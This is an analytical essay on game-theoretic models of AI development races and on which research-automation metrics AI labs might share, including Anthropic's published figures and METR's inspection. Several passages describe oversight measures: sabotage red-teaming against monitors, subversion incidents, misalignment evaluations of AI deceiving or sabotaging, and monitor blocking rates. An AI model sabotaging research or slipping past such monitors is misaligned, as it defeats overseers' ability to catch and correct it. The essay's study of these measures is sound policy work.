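*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. The team chooses only its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The larger µ is, the more the result depends on capability and the less a team can gain by skimping on safety.

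The winner's AI then works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solved this game under three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's.

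When the teams have no information, all n of them choose the same safety level, s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has a 1/n chance. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). If that exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety.

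When each team knows its own capability, a strong team expects to win, so it can be careful. A team's safety level is c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take bigger risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weaker still.

When everything is public, the leader has to consider whether the runner-up will try to overtake it. Call the gap between their capabilities Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore better for the runner-up whenever s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. If the leader chooses a safety level above Δ/e, the runner-up will overtake it, however capable the leader is.

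If two teams with e = 1, µ = 2 and capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7 each know only their own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, and the risk of disaster is 10%. If both capabilities become public, the gap of 0.1 leads the leader to cut its safety level to 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%. Publication helps if the runner-up's capability is 0.5 instead. The gap is then 1.3, so the leader takes every precaution and the risk falls from 10% to zero.

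Averaging over all the capabilities that chance could assign, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and µ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everything public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |

Laboratories already know a fair amount about themselves, so sharing metrics would move them from the middle column to the right-hand one. That raises the risk for two bitter rivals but lowers it for two milder rivals in a race where corner-cutting counts for more. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this reversal, although they state more simply in their abstract that more information increases the danger. In these examples, the number of teams affects the risk more than publication does. Going from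 two bitter rivals to five adds at least 25 points in every column, while publication among the five adds about half a point.

The left-hand column complicates the proposal that laboratories should measure their own progress better. Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to gamble. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were effectively in this position, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which route led to it. Laboratories that can forecast a model's pretraining loss are largely no longer in that position.

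### When luck decides more of the race

The best score always wins in that model, which makes a close race extremely tense. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They wrote about states and military technology, but kept most of the earlier structure. If two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

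exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and 99% when m is 50.

Publication can lead rivals to compete less if it shows they are far apart, or to cut corners if it shows they are close. When m is low, cutting corners adds little to the chance of winning, so even close rivals stay fairly careful. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, which set enmity at 0.9, public information was safer than private information when m was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. They conclude that disclosure helps in new fields and early stages, when nobody can be sure what effort will achieve, but does harm near the finish or in an established field where a small lead is enough to win.

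By that standard, 2026 is a bad time to start publishing capabilities. If the leading companies think they could soon automate AI research, as the July letter's signatories argued, they have reason to expect a lead of a few months to be decisive. Even if that belief is mistaken, the model still applies because it depends on what the competitors expect.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War cases. When the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the two countries' satellite programs were close. The United States revived its delayed project and reached orbit four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons, and no rival raced to match them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states that are known to be far behind forgo weapons in return for help with peaceful technology. Stafford and Trager modeled a similar bargain in *The IAEA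 Solution*, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

Their remaining case is the race to build intercontinental missiles. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet production, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet figures might have prevented the buildup.

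These cases can't test the model, since its authors picked them to illustrate it. The missile race also fits poorly, because the model predicts that a country that thinks it is hopelessly behind will stop competing, and the United States did the opposite. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable holds back a risky technology until it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in their model, a wider gap increases risk when enmity is high. So the calming effect of a wide gap is conditional too. The missile race is better evidence for the narrower claim that boasts nobody can check may provoke a race that accurate figures would not.

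### One figure, two reactions

The effect of a disclosure also depends on what its reader already believed. Suppose laboratory A leads with a capability of 1.6, and laboratory B publishes a metric that shows A that B's capability is 1.0. Enmity is 1, so A sets its safety equal to the lead it thinks it has.

If A had overestimated B at 1.5, it was planning for a gap of 0.1 and a 90% risk of disaster. From B's figure, A learns that the gap is 0.6 and can raise its safety to 0.6, which cuts the risk to 40%. If A had underestimated B at 0.7, it was planning for a gap of 0.9 and a 10% risk. The same figure then leads A to lower its safety from 0.9 to 0.6 and accept a 40% risk.

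However, the complacent leader was less safe than it thought, because with its safety at 0.9, A's score was only 0.7. If B had known about the mistake, it could have won with a safety level just under 0.3, which carries a risk of slightly more than 70%. Sharing B's figure provokes A, but it also prevents B from winning recklessly by surprise.

B therefore has a reason to look weaker than it is, whereas Khrushchev wanted to look stronger because he was seeking concessions rather than a careless opponent. A shouldn't be reassured by B's figures unless someone has audited them.

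### Visibility as a brake and as a spur

People who favor disclosure point to races that began because one side overestimated the other. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. AI laboratories could make the same mistake if each assumes that the others' unreleased models are more advanced than they are.

The stronger argument is that visibility lets laboratories check whether others are keeping an agreement to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modeled two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. If the more capable firm's capability outruns safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Pacing means that both advance only as fast as safety does. Internal models stay hidden for a fixed period before deployment,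 so a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development and models stay hidden for six months, the cheating firm gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress.

Fudenberg and Koh found that when the danger is low, no degree of openness will sustain pacing, because racing is more profitable. When the danger is high enough, fear of disaster sustains pacing even if the models stay hidden for a long time. At levels in between, pacing can last only if the models are revealed after a short delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten that delay.

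The same economists' model from two months earlier is less encouraging. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops developing cannot start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes. Shortening the delay usually helps. But if each firm is only somewhat confident that the other is rational enough to stop at all, a moderate improvement in transparency can make things worse. Each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. Only much faster detection restores the outcome in which both stop immediately.

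Opponents of disclosure have three main worries. Figures on how a laboratory divides its compute could show rivals which research is paying off. Evidence that automated research works could attract investors, whose money would pay for more of it. And a laggard that sees how far behind it is might take more risks to catch up. The last worry has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, and falling behind pushed them towards unsafe development. Players in a game risk much less than a company does, but the result still counts against the idea that a laggard will see the gap and give up.

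Publishing metrics could intensify competition, although a common objection is that laboratories are already racing as hard as they can. On this view, competitors and investors already know roughly what is going on, and publication would mainly inform the people who might restrain the laboratories. An episode recounted in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) suggests that laboratories could still race harder. OpenAI reported starting a dedicated effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. If a rumor can redirect researchers that quickly, a published figure probably can too. The episode does not show that OpenAI took fewer precautions.

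Ding models a laboratory that can publish proof of a dangerous capability. The warning lets defenders fix the problem, but it also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, and a rival may speed up in response. In one numerical example, the rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings. When laboratories can also warn defenders confidentially, the figure falls to 8%, and warnings reduce the risk of an accident more than six times as much as before. Ding also finds that voluntary warnings lower the overall risk if a laboratory's only reward for issuing them is a smaller chance of an accident that would hurt it too. This is no longer guaranteed when there are outside rewards, because laboratories may then issue warnings that add more risk by speeding up rivals than they remove by helping defenders.

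The case for sharing development metrics is weaker than the case for sharing warnings. A warning can help a laboratory patch its software, but the news that AI does a third of a rival's research can improve safety only indirectly, through better policy or an agreement to slow down, while its effect on competition is immediate. This favors confidential sharing, though laboratories would then need some other assurance that their rivals were keeping to the agreement. An evaluator could provide this by reporting only whether each laboratory had stayed within an agreed limit.

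### Which assumptions matter today

Armstrong and colleagues' alarming result depends on winner-takes-all competition. The leader abandons its precautions because coming second is worth so little. For a given lead, halving the enmity doubles the safety level the leader can maintain, up to the maximum. This assumption doesn't describe today's market, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell frontier models. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that first-mover advantages lead firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also delay to learn from their rivals' experiments. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish competitor. Automated research could still make a short lead permanent, and laboratories that expect this will behave as though the winner takes all.

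The number of competitors can also change. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei counted three to five American companies that could make frontier or near-frontier models, and said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had joined them. The average gap between the best two teams shrinks as teams are added, from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth with five. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) identify a critical number of firms above which firms race even though they expect the result to be bad for them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it toward speed. New entrants attracted by published metrics could therefore do more damage than anything the existing laboratories learned about one another. A metric that discouraged entrants by showing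 how far ahead the leaders were would have the opposite effect.

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, each competitor chooses its safety level once, with no agreement to keep and no chance to respond to cheating. This biases the results against disclosure, which is probably most useful for checking agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that information could play a different role where agreements are possible. Both groups also assume that public information is true, which biases the results in favor of disclosure. Laboratories' own figures can't be assumed true without outside verification, which embedded evaluators have only begun to provide. If laboratories publish comparable figures before they agree on any limit, they will learn how close the race is but have no promises to check. It would be safer to agree on the limit and the means of verification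 first.

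## Which metrics could be shared, and with whom

Some metrics would tell a rival more than others. A poll of how useful staff find AI reveals very little, whereas a breakdown of a laboratory's compute may show where it expects its next advance to come from. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics and assesses how hard each would be to collect and how sensitive it would be to share.

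They wanted to know how far companies have automated their research, whether automation is speeding up AI progress, and whether people can still oversee the work. They define an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap if AI agents write more code than anyone can review, or narrow it by giving researchers more time to review. The data available in early 2026 came mainly from benchmarks, which mostly cover software engineering and cannot show how often AI's mistakes get past reviewers.

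### Fourteen metrics in four groups

Experimental metrics come from tests of AI systems, survey metrics from questions to staff, operational metrics from monitoring everyday research, and organizational metrics from budgets, staffing records and internal rules.

| Group | Metric | What it tracks | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI R&D evaluations | How well AI performs research tasks in tests | High | Low |
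| Experimental | Human–AI comparisons | How AI alone, people alone and mixed teams do on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Oversight red-teaming | How often monitoring catches deliberate sabotage in a trial | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Misalignment evaluations | Whether AI deceives, sabotages or cheats in tests | High | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Compute efficiency | How much less compute a given performance needs each year | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
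| Survey | Staff views | How much researchers use AI and think it speeds them up | High | Low |
| Survey | High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | High |
| Operational | Researcher time | How researchers divide their hours among activities | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Operational | Oversight retrospectives | How many of AI's outputs have defects, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
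| Operational | Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organizational | Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Organizational | Compute distribution | How compute divides among training, experiments and use | Moderate to high | High |
| Organizational | Capital share | Compute as a percentage of R&D spending | High | Moderate |
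| Organizational | Permission lists | What AI may do with and without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

In oversight red-teaming, a company tells an AI system to sabotage research inside a sealed copy of its real infrastructure, and records what share of the attempts the company's monitoring catches. Subversion incidents are sabotage attempts that nobody requested, made during real work. In oversight retrospectives, the company randomly samples AI output, such as code changes, and compares defect rates in work that people reviewed closely and work they barely looked at.

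Measuring how researchers spend their time would require software that sorts what is on their screens into categories, such as designing experiments or checking an AI agent's output. Chan and colleagues would treat a shift from doing research to directing and checking AI as strong evidence of automation. However, the measure has become harder to interpret. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on how long each task takes.

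The ratings are judgments and aren't entirely consistent. Chan and colleagues list AI's part in high-stakes decisions among the most feasible ways to start tracking oversight, but rate its feasibility as low to moderate because a company would first have to settle which decisions count. They also advise reading the metrics together, since more AI involvement in major decisions would be much more worrying if defects in AI's work were rising too.

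### Why a staff survey is easier to share than a compute budget

Chan and colleagues rate all five experimental metrics as low or low to moderate in sensitivity. Companies already publish many results of this kind. The other nine metrics describe a company's actual work, and the paper rates all but two of them, staff views and researchers' time, as moderate or higher.

A survey might ask how many hours a week AI saves on a task, or how far it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. The answers would show a rival that staff feel faster, but not which methods made them faster or whether that impression is accurate. Companies may want to publish good results to attract recruits and customers. Anthropic published some answers from an internal survey in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5.

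Surveys are subjective, which makes them harmless to share but also weak evidence. People may overrate a new tool, then underrate it once they expect its help. When AI has taken over a task completely, staff may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave it out of their answers, so a survey can miss the most fully automated tasks.

Compute figures are more objective, and laboratories already keep them because they have to control costs and reserve hardware months ahead for large training runs. But the figures would show rivals how much compute a laboratory has and how productively it uses it. If the share of compute going to reinforcement learning doubled, a rival could guess that reinforcement learning was paying off. Many frontier companies stopped disclosing their pretraining compute in 2024.

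Outsiders can estimate some of the sensitive figures even if laboratories don't share them. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent researchers use sources such as LinkedIn to estimate headcount, and public information on spending to estimate how compute is divided, although spending data isn't detailed enough to estimate the finer categories.

Sensitivity also depends on the level of detail and on who is ahead. A company could announce that its AI systems cannot change production code without approval, but keep the full list of permissions private because it might reveal security weaknesses. A company whose compute efficiency is improving quickly may advertise it, while a company that is falling behind would rather not reveal its position. Chan and colleagues expect that even with ordinary test scores, the least sensitive metric, companies will volunteer strong results and may leave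 out weak ones.

### Four metrics for governments

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, and name four promising metrics to start with: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute distribution and capital share. They rate two of these as highly sensitive, because surveying AI's role in decisions would reveal a company's strategy, and reporting its compute distribution would reveal its resources. Publicizing subversion incidents could undermine confidence in a company's products and expose specific vulnerabilities.

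Capital share is less sensitive than headcount or permission lists, both of which Chan and colleagues omit from their list without explaining why. They do note that standardized tax definitions of R&D could make capital share easier to compare across companies, which would help a government that wants to add up the figures.

They suggest that the reports might be industry-wide aggregates. In a confidential aggregate, a trusted body compiles a total or average and keeps each company's figure secret. This protects the companies but can hide what officials most need to know. Suppose five laboratories count how many of their high-stakes decisions followed an AI recommendation without significant changes, and the average is 40%. All five could be at 40%, or one could be at 80% and the other four at 30%. Officials worried about runaway acceleration would care more about the laboratory at 80% than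 about the average.

Averages also reveal a little about individual figures. Each of the five laboratories can use its own figure to work out the average of the other four, and if only two laboratories took part, each could work out the other's figure exactly.

### How a training run can look like automation

Capital share is the simplest of the four to calculate:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

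As AI takes over work that people used to do, money should move from salaries to compute, raising compute's share of total R&D spending, which covers salaries, compute and everything else. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory's compute share rises from 60% to 75% in a year, for one of two reasons.

| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2, with more automation | Year 2, with one large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
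| Compute for R&D | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Staff | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Capital share | 60% | 75% | 75% |

In the automation case, the laboratory spends $3 billion running AI research agents and cuts its salary bill by $1 billion. In the other case, the same people work as before, but the laboratory spends an extra $6 billion training one very large model. Anyone who saw only the capital share could not tell the two cases apart. If no such training run took place in the third year, the share would fall back to 60%, and automation would seem to have reversed.

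Price changes can distort the metric in the other direction. If compute became a third cheaper, the laboratory that automated its research would pay $6 billion for the same agents and experiments, and its capital share would be 67% instead of 75%. Chan and colleagues mention changes in compute prices, larger training runs and waste as reasons the metric is ambiguous.

They propose reading capital share alongside compute distribution, which could show whether the extra money in the example went on training models or on running them. But they rate compute distribution as one of the two most sensitive metrics, and the comparison only helps readers who can see it. Capital share may therefore be safe to publish only on its own, in which case it is hard to interpret.

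### Two compute splits from the same work

Companies may sort the same work into different categories, which would make their figures on compute distribution hard to compare. The most important category to track is internal inference, the compute a company uses to run finished models for its own purposes, such as coding and research agents. Chan and colleagues suggest that a rise in internal inference, especially compared with the compute that serves customers, could be a sign of automation.

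Suppose two laboratories each use 100 units of compute in the same way. Pretraining the next model takes 40 units, and small pilot runs to test its recipe take 10. Reinforcement learning takes 20, of which 12 go to letting the model attempt problems and 8 to updating it afterwards. Running research agents takes 10, and serving customers takes 20.

| Category | Laboratory A reports | Laboratory B reports |
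|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 50 | 40 |
| Experimentation | 0 | 10 |
| Post-training | 20 | 8 |
| Internal inference | 10 | 22 |
| Serving customers | 20 | 20 |

Laboratory A counts pilot runs as pretraining and all of reinforcement learning as post-training. Laboratory B counts pilot runs as experiments and the model's practice attempts during reinforcement learning as internal inference, because they involve running a model rather than changing it. Both choices are defensible, but they make B appear to use more compute on internal AI than on its customers, while A appears to use half as much. An official comparing them would conclude that B had automated far more of its research.

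A common rulebook or a shared classifier that labels each job on a company's computers could fix this, but Chan and colleagues think the necessary systems would still have to be built. Even with perfect classification, a rise in internal inference as a proportion of the total could have other explanations, such as the loss of a large customer.

### What the CSET workshop would collect first

Participants in the workshop behind *When AI Builds AI* ranked indicators in a different way, by marking which seemed especially feasible to collect and which seemed especially valuable. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, held the workshop behind closed doors over a day and a half.

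Toner and colleagues marked three indicators as both especially valuable and easy to collect: AI's ability to complete tasks that take people a long time, measurements of how fast AI research is progressing, and researchers' own impressions. The measurements of progress include figures such as the compute needed to reach a fixed pretraining loss, which is close to Chan and colleagues' compute efficiency. They marked the size and sophistication of the tasks that companies delegate to AI only as valuable, and the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public model only as easy to collect.

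The distribution of R&D spending got neither mark, although Chan and colleagues want governments to collect two metrics of that kind. The disagreement is more notable because Toner took part in a preliminary workshop and survey for their paper, so the two analyses are not fully independent. It probably reflects different aims. The CSET workshop was meant to find evidence that could distinguish between rival forecasts, and spending data would be slow to do that. Chan and colleagues were also asking what a company could report with little extra effort.

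Toner and colleagues describe a ladder for testing research ability, with engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. They knew of benchmarks for the lower two rungs but none for the upper two. A realistic test of research strategy would need a working codebase and records of past experiments. Companies keep theirs private, and a model may have seen any public ones during training. As a partial substitute, Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how quickly AI moves from one rung to the next.

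They give three reasons why companies release so little. Companies often have no incentive to pay to collect the figures, some figures are commercially sensitive, and companies may release only what supports a story that attracts investors. Only commercial sensitivity is a reason to keep the figures confidential. A government or foundation could pay for the collection, and an agreed list of metrics would make it obvious when a company had left out an unflattering one.

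Participants generally wanted more transparency but disagreed about how much should be compulsory or public. Toner and colleagues describe a two-tier option, with detailed figures going to the government and a more general report to everyone. They were wary of strict legal duties. Some participants with government experience said that frontier companies were willing to share information informally, and a legal duty might give company lawyers more control over what officials hear. The metrics written into law could also soon go out of date.

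### Capability tests are getting harder to use

Capability tests would be the natural metric to share first, since Chan and colleagues give them the highest rating for both feasibility and sensitivity, and outsiders can run them on public models. But the tests are becoming less useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities have also become harder to measure.

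METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The measure depends on having enough tasks that the best models still fail, and on knowing how long people take to do them. By March, METR was short of both. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could complete nearly all of the tasks in the test, few of the tasks were very long, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person.

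The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. Plausible errors in these times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. For example, if errors change two models' horizons from 5 and 10 hours to 10 and 20, the later model's horizon is still twice the earlier one's. The main bias the check could not rule out is that METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks.

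This matters if the figures are used to trigger a rule. A rule that applied when models could do a week's work might take effect several months early or late. A rule based on faster growth would be less prone to this error, but growth can also mislead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long were nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

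METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, models kept improving quickly on tasks that a computer can check, such as coding, but were weaker on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tests like these get closer to the upper rungs of the CSET ladder, but experts have to grade them, which makes them slower and harder to repeat than a coding benchmark.

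Companies' internal figures may not match test results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared the length of research tasks that OpenAI and Google said their models could do in-house, with 80% success, with the lengths predicted from the models' ECI scores. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Some of the gap must come from the extrapolation, and some from comparing tidy test problems with messy real work. The gap still suggests that outsiders who rely on benchmarks could badly overestimate automation, and that a company might sometimes calm fears by publishing its internal figures.

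### Late figures and understated ones

Figures about real work arrive late. Most of the fourteen metrics are lagging indicators, which record automation that has already happened, and Chan and colleagues warn that by the time they look alarming, there may be much less time to intervene. Capability tests can give earlier warning, but they are poor predictors of how much a company will automate.

A small change in a metric can also accompany a large change in the speed of research. Toner and colleagues describe the possibility that the tasks AI can't do will hold back everything else, as in Amdahl's law from computer science. If AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research runs at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast as before. At 50%, the threshold that Sarma and colleagues gave as an example of a trigger, the limit is twice the original speed. At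 90% it is ten times, and a rise of only five points, to 95%, doubles it to twenty. Chan and colleagues also worry that automating one final bottleneck could transform the pace of progress but barely change the metrics.

They also expect that companies could understate their automation because they fear government intervention, and that researchers may play down AI's part in major decisions to protect their reputations. A confidential report to a government can't impress investors, so companies have one less reason not to underreport. The four metrics that Chan and colleagues would send to governments are therefore among those that most need an outside check.

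They propose that independent organizations corroborate the figures or collect them under a standard procedure. For example, if an outside body ran the same staff survey at every laboratory, the answers would be easier to compare and harder to adjust. Companies have already given outsiders some of the necessary access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how they used those models themselves. However, METR could not always pass on what it learned, as the redactions to its November assessment of Anthropic showed.

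## Anthropic's published figures and an outside inspection

Anthropic published three measurements of its own development on September 17, 2026, five days after Amodei's essay on pacing. METR's staff were already working inside the company, and METR released its assessment on November 5. Readers can compare what the company chose to report with an outsider's conclusions about roughly the same period.

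Anthropic wanted to give the public, third parties and governments a better view of frontier development, and it expected its published figures to change if companies agreed to slow down. It planned to give evaluators from several organizations about as much access as its own risk assessors have, partly so they could monitor these figures.

### The share of research that Claude leads

For the first measurement, Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels of automation for self-driving cars. At AL0, AI plays no part in the work. The middle levels cover assistance and collaboration. At AL4, AI leads, doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise, and at AL5 it needs no people.

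*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and listed about 15,000 model development tasks. It sorted these into a hierarchy of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them in the most specific tier. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

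By this method, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous. RAND's example of a trigger for government planning was AI automating more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic is about halfway to that trigger if automation means AI leads the work, and far past it if collaboration also counts.

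The rise from under 1% to 26% may also look more sudden than the change behind it. If the tasks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a level, the share above the AL4 line goes from 1% to 26% when the average task moves up by about 0.84 of a level. Even if AI's contribution grows steadily, the share climbs fastest as the middle of the curve reaches the line. An extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), depends heavily on the shape of the curve. It has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly coming close to full automation by the end of that year.

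A more basic weakness is that Claude investigated and rated its own contribution. The second Claude model may share the blind spots of the first, and written records may leave out decisions that people made in conversation. Outside experts could rate a random sample of the same tasks to see how far their ratings differ from Claude's. The task list dates from July and may describe February's work poorly. The percentage also depends on how tasks are weighted. If Claude led 26 of every 100 kinds of task, but those kinds took up only 10% of researchers' time, its share of the work could be reported as either 26% or 10%.

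### Oversight totals and a week of compute

The second measurement is of how well Anthropic can see what its agents do and intervene. One system checks actions before agents carry them out. In August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, according to IT之家, which comes to more than 20,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. These totals don't include what the monitors missed, so a low blocking rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor was poor. The deliberate sabotage trials that Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed would help distinguish these explanations.

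For the third measurement, Anthropic estimated how it divided its AI research compute from July 13 to July 20. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives two of the shares, about 6% for safety work and about 12% for AI-driven research and development. Chan, Padarath and colleagues had rated compute distribution as one of the most sensitive metrics, but Anthropic published some of it. A rival would learn less from these percentages than from the amounts of compute.

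A single week is a short sample. If a large training run had doubled the total the following week, the safety share would have fallen from 6% to 3% without anyone doing less safety work. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than frontier training, so the share does not measure the company's overall effort on safety. The figure would be more useful if Anthropic published it every quarter, using the same categories and noting any large training runs.

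### Code counts for investors

According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions that month. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. In June, Anthropic had put the second-quarter figure at eight times that level. If both figures measure the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. But the June figure was for a typical engineer, and the later one may be an average, which a few people running many agents could pull far higher.

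Tom's Hardware had described the June figures as self-reported and unaudited, and noted that they appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public. The October filing is different because US law lets investors sue over material misstatements and misleading omissions in the documents that register shares for sale, which gives a company good reason to count its code correctly. Even an accurate count of code is not a good measure of research, though, and Anthropic had already conceded in June that its eightfold figure overstated the gain in productivity.

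Liability can also lead a company to disclose information it might otherwise leave vague. Leaving a risk out of a share prospectus may land a company in court, whereas leaving it out of a blog post may only hurt its credibility. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes a warning in Anthropic's registration document that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold its own safety policy sets for dramatically accelerated progress.

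### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR began its work inside Anthropic on August 12 and finished on October 29, using a team whose combined hours matched those of roughly 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 person-weeks. The team held about 15 interviews with staff and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Mowshowitz reprints a passage from the assessment that also lists metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding it up, and forecasts of a future model's metrics.

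This was far more than outsiders usually see, but Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. For unreleased models, METR therefore relied at least partly on scores that Anthropic supplied.

METR relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic. Anthropic did give it free tokens (the units of text AI companies use to measure model usage), which METR used mostly to analyze data. Chan and Huamani reported that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. An inspector who needs a company's invitation has some reason to stay on good terms with it, although METR's conclusion was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

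### How the ECI turns test scores into a pace

METR's main published estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as the AECI. The ECI gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))).

Epoch AI fits all of these values at once to match the known scores as closely as possible. It can then compare two models that were never given the same test by using other models that were given both tests. Plotting the models' capabilities against their dates gives a trend whose slope is the pace of progress.

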